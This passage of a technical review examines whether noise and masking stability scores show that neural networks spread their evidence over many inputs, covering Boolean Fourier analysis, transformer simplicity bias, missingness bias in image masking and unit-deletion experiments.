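The copy is stable because noise usually misses the one input it depends on. In the vote, noise flips about 50 of the 1,001 ballots every time. This typically shifts the margin by about 14 votes, and the margin is typically about 32, so noise often overturns a close vote. Spreading the vote over more inputs makes it less stable. Its stability is 0.86 with three voters and falls towards (2/π) arcsin 0.9, or about 0.71, as the number of voters grows.

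The vote has two and a half times the average sensitivity of the parity but twice its stability. Single inputs account for about 64 percent of the sum of the vote's squared coefficients, and the rest trails off over larger and larger sets. Average sensitivity multiplies each squared coefficient by the size of its set, so the larger sets contribute most of the total, while noise stability gives them almost no weight.

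No balanced function, meaning one that outputs +1 and −1 equally often, can be more stable than the copy, whose stability is ρ. A balanced function's empty-set coefficient is zero, so every remaining term in the stability formula has at least one factor of ρ, and the sum cannot exceed ρ. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) describes this result in terms of elections, where the voting scheme most resistant to errors in the votes is a dictatorship. An unbalanced function can score higher, and a constant function scores 1, so a fair comparison first subtracts the square of each function's average output from its stability.

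The vote does win once the rules exclude dictators. The "majority is stablest" theorem, which *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves in a strong form, covers balanced functions in which no input has much influence. Their stability satisfies

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)\le\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho+\text{error}$$

with an error that vanishes as the largest influence, τ, goes to zero. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that the only low-influence functions to come close to the bound are themselves close to weighted majority votes.

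The theorem requires low influence because the copy, with a stability of 0.90, would otherwise break the bound of 0.71. A balanced yes-or-no function with a stability far above 0.71 at ρ = 0.9 must therefore have at least one input with substantial influence. So for independent inputs, a very high score is evidence of concentration, not spread. The theorem does not give a practical threshold, though, because its error shrinks only like log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ), with a further factor of 1/(1 − ρ). This is far too slow to be informative for a few hundred inputs.

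### When spreading the evidence helps

Considering how the inputs are related reconciles this result with the variance formula for masked sums, in which a large effective number of parts makes the output stable.

For a weighted sum Σwᵢxᵢ of independent ±1 inputs, with the usual division by q, the variance under masking is (1 − q)/q times Σwᵢ². The sum Σwᵢ² is also the variance of the output across the data. If it is fixed at 1, the masking variance is (1 − q)/q whether one input has a weight of 1 or a hundred inputs have weights of 0.1, so spreading the weights does not make the output more stable. The hundred contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the square of their sum is on average no larger than the sum of their squares, and the effective number of parts averages 1.

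If all n inputs are identical, by contrast, spreading the weight evenly divides the masking variance by n, just as it cut the dropout penalty to a tenth for ten identical inputs. In between, if every pair of inputs has correlation r and the weights are equal,

$$\frac{\text{variance under masking}}{\text{variance across the data}}=\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 inputs, the last factor divides the variance by 2 at a correlation of 0.01, by 11 at 0.1 and by 100 at 1. Even weak agreement among many inputs therefore greatly increases stability.

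Agreement among the inputs can also reverse the ranking of the copy and the vote. Suppose each of 101 inputs matches a hidden label 60 percent of the time, independently given the label. If noise flips 5 percent of the inputs, a copy of one input keeps its output 95 percent of the time. By a normal approximation, the majority vote keeps its output about 98 percent of the time. The vote also matches the label about 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the copy, so the distributed reading is right in this setting.

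Stability depends on the correlation between the inputs' weighted contributions. If a model gives opposite weights to two correlated inputs, their contributions cancel and the output becomes less stable. Stability therefore increases with redundancy in the data as the model uses it. When units are masked, the network can also create this redundancy itself, for example by encoding the same logo in a thousand units.

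### What a high score implies about a network

Stability does limit how many inputs a function combines at once. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) therefore propose noise stability as a measure of simplicity for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their inputs are normally distributed, so a family of polynomials replaces the products, but the stability formula keeps the same form.

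Write W_k for the total of the squared coefficients on terms of degree k, meaning k inputs multiplied together in the ±1 case. Suppose that f keeps at least a share 1 − δ of its squared size under noise. Terms below degree T keep at most all of their weight, and terms of degree T or higher keep at most a share ρ^T, so

$$(1-\delta)\|f\|^2\le\sum_k\rho^kW_k\le\|f\|^2-(1-\rho^T)\sum_{k\ge T}W_k$$

Rearranging gives a limit on the tail:

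$$\sum_{k\ge T}W_k\le\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^T}\,\|f\|^2$$

The tail is at most a share ε of the total if ρ^T ≤ 1 − δ/ε, which means

$$T\ge\frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\delta/\varepsilon}}{\log\frac1\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.6, so at most a tenth of the function's squared size lies on terms of degree 7 or higher. The version in the paper's main text has a sign error that makes the right-hand side negative, so every T would qualify. The proof in the appendix has the correct form.

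One cannot conclude from the lemma that f depends on few inputs, because a function of low degree can depend on many. For example, a plain average of 256 tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) has degree 1. A constant part of the output also limits what the lemma shows, because it inflates the score. If the average output is zero, f keeps at most a share ρ of its squared size, so δ is at least 1 − ρ. In the example above, δ = 0.05 is possible only if a constant makes up at least half of f's squared size.

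Haris and colleagues compared upper limits on the tail at degree 15 for four language models reading 256 tokens:

| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma | 4.3% | 1.57% |
| BERT | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |

They describe the limits from noise stability as more accurate. The limits are tighter, so they are more informative if valid, but there was no direct measurement of the tail to check them against. Much of the tightness may also come from a constant part of the output. For an output with an average of zero, no choice of ρ brings the lemma's limit at degree 15 below 1/15, or 6.7 percent. If the figures come from the lemma as stated, a constant must account for at least 70 percent of the squared output in BERT and RoBERTa, and over 99 percent in GPT-2. Subtracting it would loosen the limits considerably.

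The measurements of influence are more informative. Haris and colleagues measured each token's influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma as the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that token. Between 5 and 10 of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. Every token had some influence, and the first and last consistently had the most.

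Haris and colleagues contrast the 5 to 10 tokens with the 1,024 that a classical theorem about average sensitivity would allow. That contrast means little, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total, and the input has only 256 tokens. The concentration is still a problem for the distributed reading, since the same models score as highly stable. But the concentration may be partly an effect of position, because models often direct attention to the first token whatever it is. A gradient also measures the effect of a small change to a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

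### Rewarding stability during training

Haris and colleagues also trained networks to be stable. At each training step, they also ran the network on a copy of the input with some tokens replaced by random ones, and rewarded overlap between the two sets of output probabilities. They tested this on tasks that show grokking, where accuracy on new examples improves suddenly after a long plateau.

On addition modulo 113, the reward cut the number of training steps before the improvement from about 4,500 to 3,300. On noisy sparse parity, where the label is the parity of two or three hidden bits with some labels flipped, the speed-up was about 35 percent. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the network reached 70 percent accuracy at predicting the next token within 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

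The headline figures of 35 and 75 percent are not quite comparable. The WikiText-2 figure counts the steps saved, and by that count modular addition saved 27 percent. The WikiText-2 experiment also used only 1,000 training examples of 20 tokens each and a vocabulary of 500. All runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to know how much the gains would vary with other seeds. The overlap between two sets of probabilities is largest when both put all the probability on the same answer, so the method rewards confidence as well as stability, which may explain part of the speed-up.

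The parity task also shows why higher stability is not always better, since a network that stayed highly stable on this task would not have learned the answer. A parity of k bits has a stability of ρ^k, which is 0.125 for three bits at ρ = 0.5. The untrained transformer was much more stable than this. Its stability then fell towards that of the target function, starting before accuracy on new examples improved.

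### Transformers favour stable functions

Transformers generally tend to be highly stable before training. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They drew the weights at random and measured how often flipping one of 20 input bits changed the output. For a typical function chosen at random, it would change half the time. The rate was usually much lower for transformers than for LSTMs, although under the initialisation schemes common in practice both rates were low and the gap was smaller.

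The difference persisted through training. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits, the transformers learned less sensitive functions. Transformers also learned parities of 4 hidden bits out of 40 almost perfectly, even with 5 to 20 percent of the training labels flipped, while LSTMs memorised the errors and did no better than chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain this success. They also did not find consistently lower sensitivity in transformers on two collections of film reviews, so the effect may be weaker on real text.

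Hahn and Rofin (2024) offered an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proving that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of a long input, tiny random changes to its weights alter its output substantially. Up to a small correction, the average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by twice the input length. As the input gets longer, this ratio stays at one half for the parity of the input bits but shrinks to zero for a majority vote or a copy of the first bit. For a transformer to learn parity, training would therefore have to find and keep a very precise setting of the weights.

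But average sensitivity does not fully account for the preference. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) counted the strings on which no single flip changes the output. A majority vote has very many of these, because most votes are not close. A function that copies the first bit has none, because flipping that bit always changes the output. They proved that when functions have too few of these strings, the weight settings that compute them on inputs of every length have zero volume among all possible settings, and they conclude that transformers cannot learn those functions. In their experiments, transformers reliably learned the majority vote.

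This gives some support to the distributed reading, because transformers cannot learn the concentrated function when inputs are long enough. The result does not rule out success at any particular length, and Bhattamishra and colleagues had trained transformers to copy one bit out of as many as 700. For inputs of ordinary size, then, a transformer can be stable because of its architecture, before it has learned any features, so an untrained network of the same design is a useful baseline for a stability score.

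Further training may lower the stability score. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built artificial versions of a Wikipedia dataset that kept only interactions among a limited number of tokens. They tracked how well a small BERT-like network predicted each version as it trained on the real text. The network stopped improving on the versions with simple interactions after about 60 passes through the data, but kept improving on those with more complex interactions. Noise damages complex interactions more, so one would expect the better-trained network to be less stable. Haris and colleagues did see stability fall in the WikiText-2 network they trained without the stability reward.

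### When the stable function is wrong

A preference for stable functions helps limit errors on noisy inputs. If a function is wrong on a share ε of clean inputs and noise flips each bit with probability p, its error on the noisy inputs is at most ε + p·I[f], where I[f] is its average sensitivity. A function with 2 percent error and an average sensitivity of 3 has at most 5 percent error when each bit flips with probability 1 percent.

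Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, studied the opposite situation, in which the noise is in the training inputs and the network should work on clean ones. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network. The best predictor for such data outputs the more likely label given the noisy bits. With ±1 labels, it is the sign of

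$$T_\rho f(x)=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad \rho=1-2p$$

Flipping some of the input bits shrinks the high-degree terms of the true function, so the best predictor is usually simpler than the true function. A random function of many bits has an average sensitivity of half the number of bits. According to a formula that Peters and colleagues derive, flipping 20 percent of the bits reduces the best predictor's average sensitivity to about a third of the number of bits.

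Parities, and majority votes of an odd number of bits, are exceptions, because the best predictor for them is the true function. Transformers learned these well from noisy inputs, and on the majority votes a typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But across 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers generally missed the true function while predicting the noisy data about as well as possible. That result alone does not show that a bias towards simplicity caused the errors, since any learner that fits the noisy data as well as possible would end up with the wrong function.

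Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function with a simpler alternative that was only slightly more accurate on noisy data. They chose one that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of eight bits are on, with a flip rate of 20 percent. The best predictor for the noisy data outputs 1 when two, three or four bits are on. It is right 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.0 percent for the true function, and its average sensitivity is 2.6 instead of 3.5. With so little difference in accuracy, a preference for low sensitivity could plausibly decide between the two functions.

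The transformers moved towards the simpler function. LSTMs failed too, but by memorising the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the reward was about the right strength. This is fairly good evidence that the bias caused the failure. Comparing the two functions by stability would have favoured the simpler one, which is wrong on 11 percent of clean inputs.

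The experiments used uniformly random bits and a lot of noise. At flip rates below about 10 percent, the best predictor was usually the true function, so the problem may be rare in ordinary data. If a network receives equally noisy inputs in use, the simpler function is the better choice.

Whether a preference for simplicity helps also depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied this preference by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. The standard choice, ReLU, pushes networks towards simple functions, so they searched for alternatives that made networks more accurate on new data. The alternatives barely improved accuracy on four standard image-classification datasets. They clearly helped when the networks had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among categories,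 and there the more complex functions were more accurate. On 16 datasets of tabular data, the alternatives closed the accuracy gap between neural networks and decision trees.

Many masking experiments, including those by Shrivastava and colleagues and by Kong and Zhang, use images. If simple functions are both stable and accurate on images, stability and accuracy could rise together even if neither depends on redundant features.

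## The case that a stable score can mislead

On images, a stability score can also be high for reasons that have little to do with robust features. The network may rely on a shortcut that recurs across the image, or the score may mostly reflect how the network reacts to the mask itself, including the colour of the hidden patches.

### A texture in every patch

Take a photograph of a leopard that fills the frame, cut into 100 patches. Any single patch is enough to read the spotted coat, but reading the animal's outline takes four particular patches. If a mask keeps each patch with probability q, then

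$$\Pr[\text{coat survives}]=1-(1-q)^{100},\qquad \Pr[\text{outline survives}]=q^4$$

| Feature | Survives at q = 0.5 | Survives at q = 0.1 | Works on a pencil sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, readable in any of 100 patches | Almost always | 99.997% | No |
| Outline, needs four particular patches | 6.25% | 0.01% | Yes |

A pencil sketch of the same photograph shows the outline but not the coat. A network that relied on the coat would therefore fail on the sketch despite looking almost perfectly stable under masking, while one that relied on the outline would succeed despite looking very unstable.

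The leopard's coat also counts as fully distributed evidence. If every patch adds equally to the network's score for "leopard", the effective number of parts is 100, the largest possible value. But random masks hide patches independently, while a change of style removes the same cue from all of them at once. The dropout guarantee of Blanchet and colleagues does not cover such a change.

The example exaggerates how easily masking destroys shape, because most pictures show several recognisable parts. Suppose the 100 patches formed 25 separate groups of four, and any complete group were enough to recognise the animal. The shape would survive 80 percent of masks at q = 0.5, but only about 0.25 percent at q = 0.1. Heavy masking therefore favours repeated textures more than light masking does.

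### Evidence from shuffled patches

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, provide the main evidence that vision transformers use local cues that fail under distribution shift. They shuffled an image's patches, rotated each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covered the centre with patches copied from the border. Ordinary vision transformers still classified many of the altered images correctly. One network's accuracy was 84.1 percent on normal ImageNet images and 57.8 percent after shuffling in 32-by-32-pixel patches, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

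Qin and colleagues tested whether the features that survive shuffling are robust by training a ViT-B/16 on shuffled images only. This vision transformer reads images in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. On normal ImageNet images it reached 79.1 percent accuracy, about 5 points below a baseline of the same design trained on normal images. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, it scored 17 points below the baseline, a loss of close to half the baseline's accuracy. They conclude that the surviving features are useful but not robust.

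The 17-point loss on ImageNet-R does not by itself show that the surviving features are unusually fragile, because a network that is somewhat worse on ImageNet can be much worse on ImageNet-R for other reasons. Qin and colleagues also report that a ViT-B/16 first trained on normal images from the larger ImageNet-21k collection scored 84.4 percent on ImageNet and 38.7 percent on ImageNet-R. The same design trained only on standard ImageNet scored 79.1 percent on ImageNet, the same as the shuffled-image network, and 23.0 percent on ImageNet-R. Training on less data thus lowered the ImageNet score by about 5 points and the ImageNet-R score by about 16, almost the same losses as training on shuffled images. The comparison is imperfect, since a larger and more varied collection may help with artistic renditions in particular.

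Qin and colleagues also trained networks to rely less on these features. One penalty, "uniform", pushes the network to give every class the same probability on an altered image. The other, "distance", pushes its probabilities on the altered image away from those on the original. With rotated patches and training on standard ImageNet, they obtained these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
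|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.5 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| with uniform penalty | 72.9 | 3.7 | 47.9 | 19.9 |
| with distance penalty | 73.2 | 3.8 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| with uniform penalty | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| with distance penalty | 77.8 | 6.7 | 51.6 | 21.0 |

The gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are small, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, but they recur in many settings. For example, with the larger training collection, the distance penalty on shuffled images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 38.7 to 39.6 percent, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 over four runs.

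After training with the penalties, the networks' accuracy on altered images fell close to chance. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only about one point, less than one might expect if reliance on the surviving features had caused most of the errors there. However, a network could satisfy the uniform penalty by detecting the seams between patches, without changing how it treats normal images. A test on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another suggests that the networks did change somewhat. Among the ViT-B/16's predictions that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the texture fell from 71.7 percent before the uniform penalty to 66.5 percent after.

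These alterations differ from random masking because shuffling and rotation hide nothing, and the third always covers the centre. The experiments show that local cues are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not that networks with high masking scores depend on such cues more than other networks do.

### How much networks depend on texture

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) used random masks in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* and argued that texture does not explain the stability of transformers. They studied DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained with heavy augmentation (random alteration of the training images). The small version, DeiT-S, still classified 70 percent of ImageNet images correctly with half of the patches blacked out. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, it classified by shape more often than ResNet-50, a convolutional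 network of similar size.

Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which style transfer removes the original textures. DeiT networks trained on it held up better under random masks than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. A network can therefore be fairly stable without relying on the original textures, so a high score does not by itself show that a network relies on them. This result doesn't show that ordinary transformers ignore texture, since the ViT-B/16 that chose the texture's class 71.7 percent of the time was trained on normal images.

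But the combined images may exaggerate the role of texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in these images covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when a smoothing filter weakened the texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the image into 36 pieces and shuffled them. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. By their own measures, a nearly identical filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the 20 percent loss of accuracy probably understates how much the network depends on texture.

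For overhead images of land, however, smoothing the texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five datasets. Classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns, so the leopard example probably fits these images better than ordinary photographs. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets. A colour that runs through the whole image would survive random masks as easily as a texture.

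Burgert and colleagues also interpret tolerance of shuffling differently from Qin and colleagues. Their vision transformer kept 64 percent of its accuracy after shuffling, and they count this in its favour because it is closer to the 76 percent that human participants kept. Qin and colleagues count similar tolerance as a weakness, partly because they assume that people could not recognise the shuffled images. The human result casts doubt on that assumption, although participants had only 16 categories to choose from, and Qin and colleagues generally cut images into smaller pieces.

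Both interpretations go somewhat beyond the measurement. A network that keeps its accuracy on shuffled images does not need the arrangement of the pieces, but it may still use the arrangement when it is available. Similarly, a high masking score shows that a network does not need the hidden patches, but it does not identify the feature the network uses in the visible ones.

### When the network reacts to the mask

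Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches in each image and found that ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.1 percent, which is chance, while DeiT-S's was 70 percent. They also compared each network's representation of the whole image with its representation of the same image with half of the patches hidden. The correlation was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B, a larger transformer. The obvious interpretation is that the ResNet needs evidence from most of the image, while the transformer can use whatever is visible.

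In another of their tests, they shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 square. About two thirds of the square was black, but no part of the picture was missing. DeiT-S classified 62.9 percent of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4 percent. The smaller size may explain some of ResNet-50's failure, but DeiT-S was given the same small images. Much of ResNet-50's apparent instability may therefore be a reaction to black areas rather than to missing evidence.

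Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of reaction missingness bias. As they blacked out more random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least important patches first, and once a quarter of the image was hidden, the new predictions had little connection to the original ones.

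Transformers make it possible to hide patches without blacking them out. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a vector that also records the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of the hidden patches before those layers. Even with large parts of the image missing, their transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, and its predictions did not shift towards a few classes. When they blacked out patches instead, the transformer still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as it did with tokens removed.

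### The same network under different fills

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) presents a similar method, layer masking, for convolutional networks, which cannot simply drop patches. Layer masking carries the mask through the network. Before each convolution, it fills the edge of every masked region with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters are not applied across a sharp border. It then treats an output cell as visible if any part of the area feeding into it was visible. The network's final averaging step includes only visible cells.

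With layer masking, their ResNet-50 stayed above 70 percent accuracy with up to half of the patches hidden. That is about as high as DeiT-S with black patches, although they still found DeiT networks more robust overall. The next table shows how often the predictions of two versions of ResNet-50 stayed the same as their original ones, averaged over all masking fractions from none of the image to all of it. One version had ordinary training, and the other was trained with augmentations that include grey areas.

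| Answers unchanged (%) | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, random patches hidden | 19.3 | 25.3 | 60.8 |
| Ordinary training, most important patches first | 35.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |
| Training with grey areas, random patches hidden | 67.1 | 74.6 | 62.2 |
| Training with grey areas, most important patches first | 63.2 | 64.4 | 55.7 |

In the first row, the score triples when layer masking replaces black fill, even though the network and its weights are unchanged. A score from a single fill therefore reveals little about the network's features.

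The second row gives another reason to distrust black and grey fill for this network. Hiding the most important patches should do more damage than hiding random ones, but with these fills it did less. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important patches are usually next to each other, while randomly hidden patches are scattered and look like a maze. Under layer masking, hiding the most important patches did more damage than hiding random ones, as expected if the score depends on the visible evidence.

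Much of the benefit of layer masking seems to come from removing false edges. Accuracy averaged 44.0 percent with grey fill and 56.0 percent with layer masking across several ways of dividing the image and ordering the patches. It was 45.0 percent when layer masking padded the holes with zeros.

Training on images with hidden areas changes the score as much as the choice of fill does. When random patches were filled with grey, a network trained on images with grey areas kept 74.6 percent of its answers, while an ordinary network kept 25.3 percent. With layer masking, the gap fell from 49 points to 1.4. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from tolerance of grey squares, not from a change in how the network spreads its evidence over the image. Grey fill gives the highest score for the network trained with grey areas, but layer masking does for the ordinary one, so the best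 fill also depends on training.

DeiT may be more stable than ResNet-50 partly because its heavy augmentation prepared it for missing patches. Jain and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a transformer and a ResNet with only random crops and flips. The transformer was still far more stable, so its architecture probably contributes too. When they retrained both networks with half of the patches missing, the ResNet became much more stable, while the transformer with dropped tokens barely changed. Training may also explain some of the stability of masked autoencoders.

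### Colour, outline and alignment

Choosing a more neutral colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the ResNet behaved much as it did with black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not fully hide their content, since one could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred image.

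The colour used to fill hidden patches also affects which patches seem important. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of an image to estimate how much each part matters to the network's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet, the rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. Someone who uses such a ranking to judge whether evidence is concentrated or distributed could therefore reach a different answer with a different fill colour.

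The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides. A mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses, for example, is itself shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this effect by hiding objects with masks of exactly their shape, then cutting each mask into quarters and moving every quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers an area of the same size but loses the object's outline. For distinctive shapes such as sunglasses and obelisks, the network with black or grey fill did better with the object hidden than expected if it had ignored the outline. The outlines of random masks are unrelated to the class, so this problem mainly affects tests that hide whole objects.

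The number of a transformer's patches that stay completely visible depends on whether the mask lines up with them. Suppose the network and the mask both use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 in all, and a random mask hides half of the image. If the two grids coincide, about 98 of the network's patches remain completely visible. If the mask is shifted by half a patch in both directions, it still hides half of the image, but each of the network's patches overlaps four mask patches, so only about 12 remain completely visible.

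Naseer and colleagues tested such a shift, and the transformers mostly remained more accurate than the ResNet, but the accuracy of ViT-L, a very large transformer, dropped markedly. Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled pieces of images. Accuracy was 57.8 percent with pieces of 32 pixels, which match the network's patches, and 32.9 percent with pieces of 24 pixels, which do not. The smaller size of the pieces probably explains part of that difference.

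### When the bias raises the score

Missingness bias makes a network look less stable than it should in most of these examples, but it can also make one look more stable. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. It tended to classify scans as healthy when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. A healthy scan would therefore usually keep its label under masking, whatever the network had learned about healthy tissue, and the network would look very stable on a test set of mostly healthy scans.

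They measure the bias by comparing how often the network chooses each class c on masked images and on whole ones:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{whole}}(c)}$$

The bias is zero if the network gives each answer equally often for whole and masked scans. If it answers "healthy" for 50 percent of whole scans and 90 percent of masked ones, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Masking can have an effect even when the bias is zero, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, half of the healthy scans could change to "tumour" while an equal number of tumour scans changed to "healthy".

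Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias with a linear correction to the network's outputs, fitted so that the answers on masked inputs matched those on whole ones. It often worked better than retraining the whole network, and they conclude that the bias can be quite superficial. The correction is less suitable for measuring stability, because an output-stability score measures how closely the masked answers match the original ones. The correction would therefore raise the score without changing the network's internal representation.

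Methods that omit the missing parts are not always safe either. On two tabular medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that a decision-tree method's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse. The ImageNet experiments provide good support for dropping tokens, but it should still be tested on other data.

### A fairer measurement

Defenders of masking stability can accept most of this and still argue that stability is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. That is plausible if robustness means coping with missing parts. It is less plausible for distribution shift, because the leopard's outline is very unstable under masking but is preserved in a sketch. A low score may be a useful warning that the network depends on a few places in the image, but the features there may still work on new data.

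Their reply to the problem of artefacts is stronger. Dropped tokens and layer masking greatly reduce the reaction to black squares, and with these methods both transformers and ResNets remain fairly stable with half of the image missing. This suggests that much of the stability is real and reflects redundancy in the images, even if the early comparisons exaggerated the difference between the two designs. The experiments suggest the following protocol:

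1. Apply the same set of random masks with several fills: black, the dataset's average colour, and a method that skips the hidden patches. If the ranking of the networks changes with the fill, the scores do not support a conclusion about their features.
2. Compare how often each network chooses each class on masked and whole images, and report the stability of each class separately.
3. Repeat the test with the mask shifted by half a patch and with patches of another size.
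4. Hide the most important patches first. This should do at least as much damage as hiding random ones, and if it does less, the network is probably reacting to the pattern of the mask.
5. Compare networks that saw the same kinds of hidden areas in training, or include a fill that none of them has seen.
6. Weaken each suspected shortcut across the whole image at once, for example by smoothing textures or removing colour. A network that is stable under random masks but fails this test probably relies on a repeated cue.

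If the networks were trained differently, a researcher can retrain them all with half of the patches hidden. But as Jain and colleagues note, what is true of these substitutes may not hold for the original networks. Smoothing and shuffling can also introduce artefacts, so the sixth step needs more than one way of weakening each cue. That step can only detect shortcuts that the researcher has thought to test.

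## Does insensitivity to deleted units show distributed features?

Deleting units inside a network avoids the problems with black squares and mask outlines. It also tests more directly whether features are distributed across units. The usual method is to switch off increasingly large random sets of units in a trained network and track its accuracy.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted units from three kinds of network: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They deleted more and more units in random order, clamping each to zero for every input, and repeated the experiment with ten different orders. Some networks had trained on correct labels and others on partly or wholly shuffled labels. A network can fit shuffled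 labels only by memorising them, so Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100 percent.

The networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much sooner as units were deleted, and they were also more sensitive to random noise in all the units. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network has more to store, so it should use more of its units, and a random deletion is more likely to hit one it needs. This is almost the opposite of concluding that the other networks spread their evidence over more units.

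A network with 1,000 units could store the labels of 1,000 images, one per unit, while another network of the same size could represent ten general patterns with 100 units each. Both networks use every unit, but deleting a random half of the units removes half of the labels from the first and leaves the second with about 50 units for each pattern. Insensitivity to deletion therefore depends on how many units the network has for each thing it must represent. A simpler function requires representing fewer things, so insensitivity is consistent with the network having learned a simpler function as well as with distributed features.

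The pattern also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images were less sensitive to deletion than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between test accuracy and the area under the deletion curve was 0.91. The learning rate varied in both sets, and the batch size also varied in the second, so these settings may have affected accuracy and sensitivity separately. The test images came from the same source as the training images, and Morcos and colleagues left distribution shift to future work.

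### Dropout, batch normalisation and the value of a deleted unit

Morcos and colleagues suspected that a network could withstand dropout by making just enough copies of the information it needs. With three copies, a dropout rate of 0.3 removes all of them only 2.7 percent of the time, but a test that deletes 80 percent of the units removes all of them 51 percent of the time.

Their experiments on handwritten digits fit this account. They trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each network lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached its training dropout rate. Past that point, networks trained on random labels were much more sensitive to deletion than those trained on correct labels. The dropout rate made little difference for the networks with correct labels. A deletion test of a network trained with dropout should therefore go well beyond the training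 rate, since stability below it may show only that the network learned to tolerate the mask.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, consistently made networks less sensitive to deletion, even though it never switches units off.

The effect of deleting a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation, much as the effect of masking an image depends on the fill colour. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their average activation harmed performance more than clamping them to zero. This may be because many units are at zero for most inputs, so the later layers were less often trained on a constant average value.

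### Large losses in single classes

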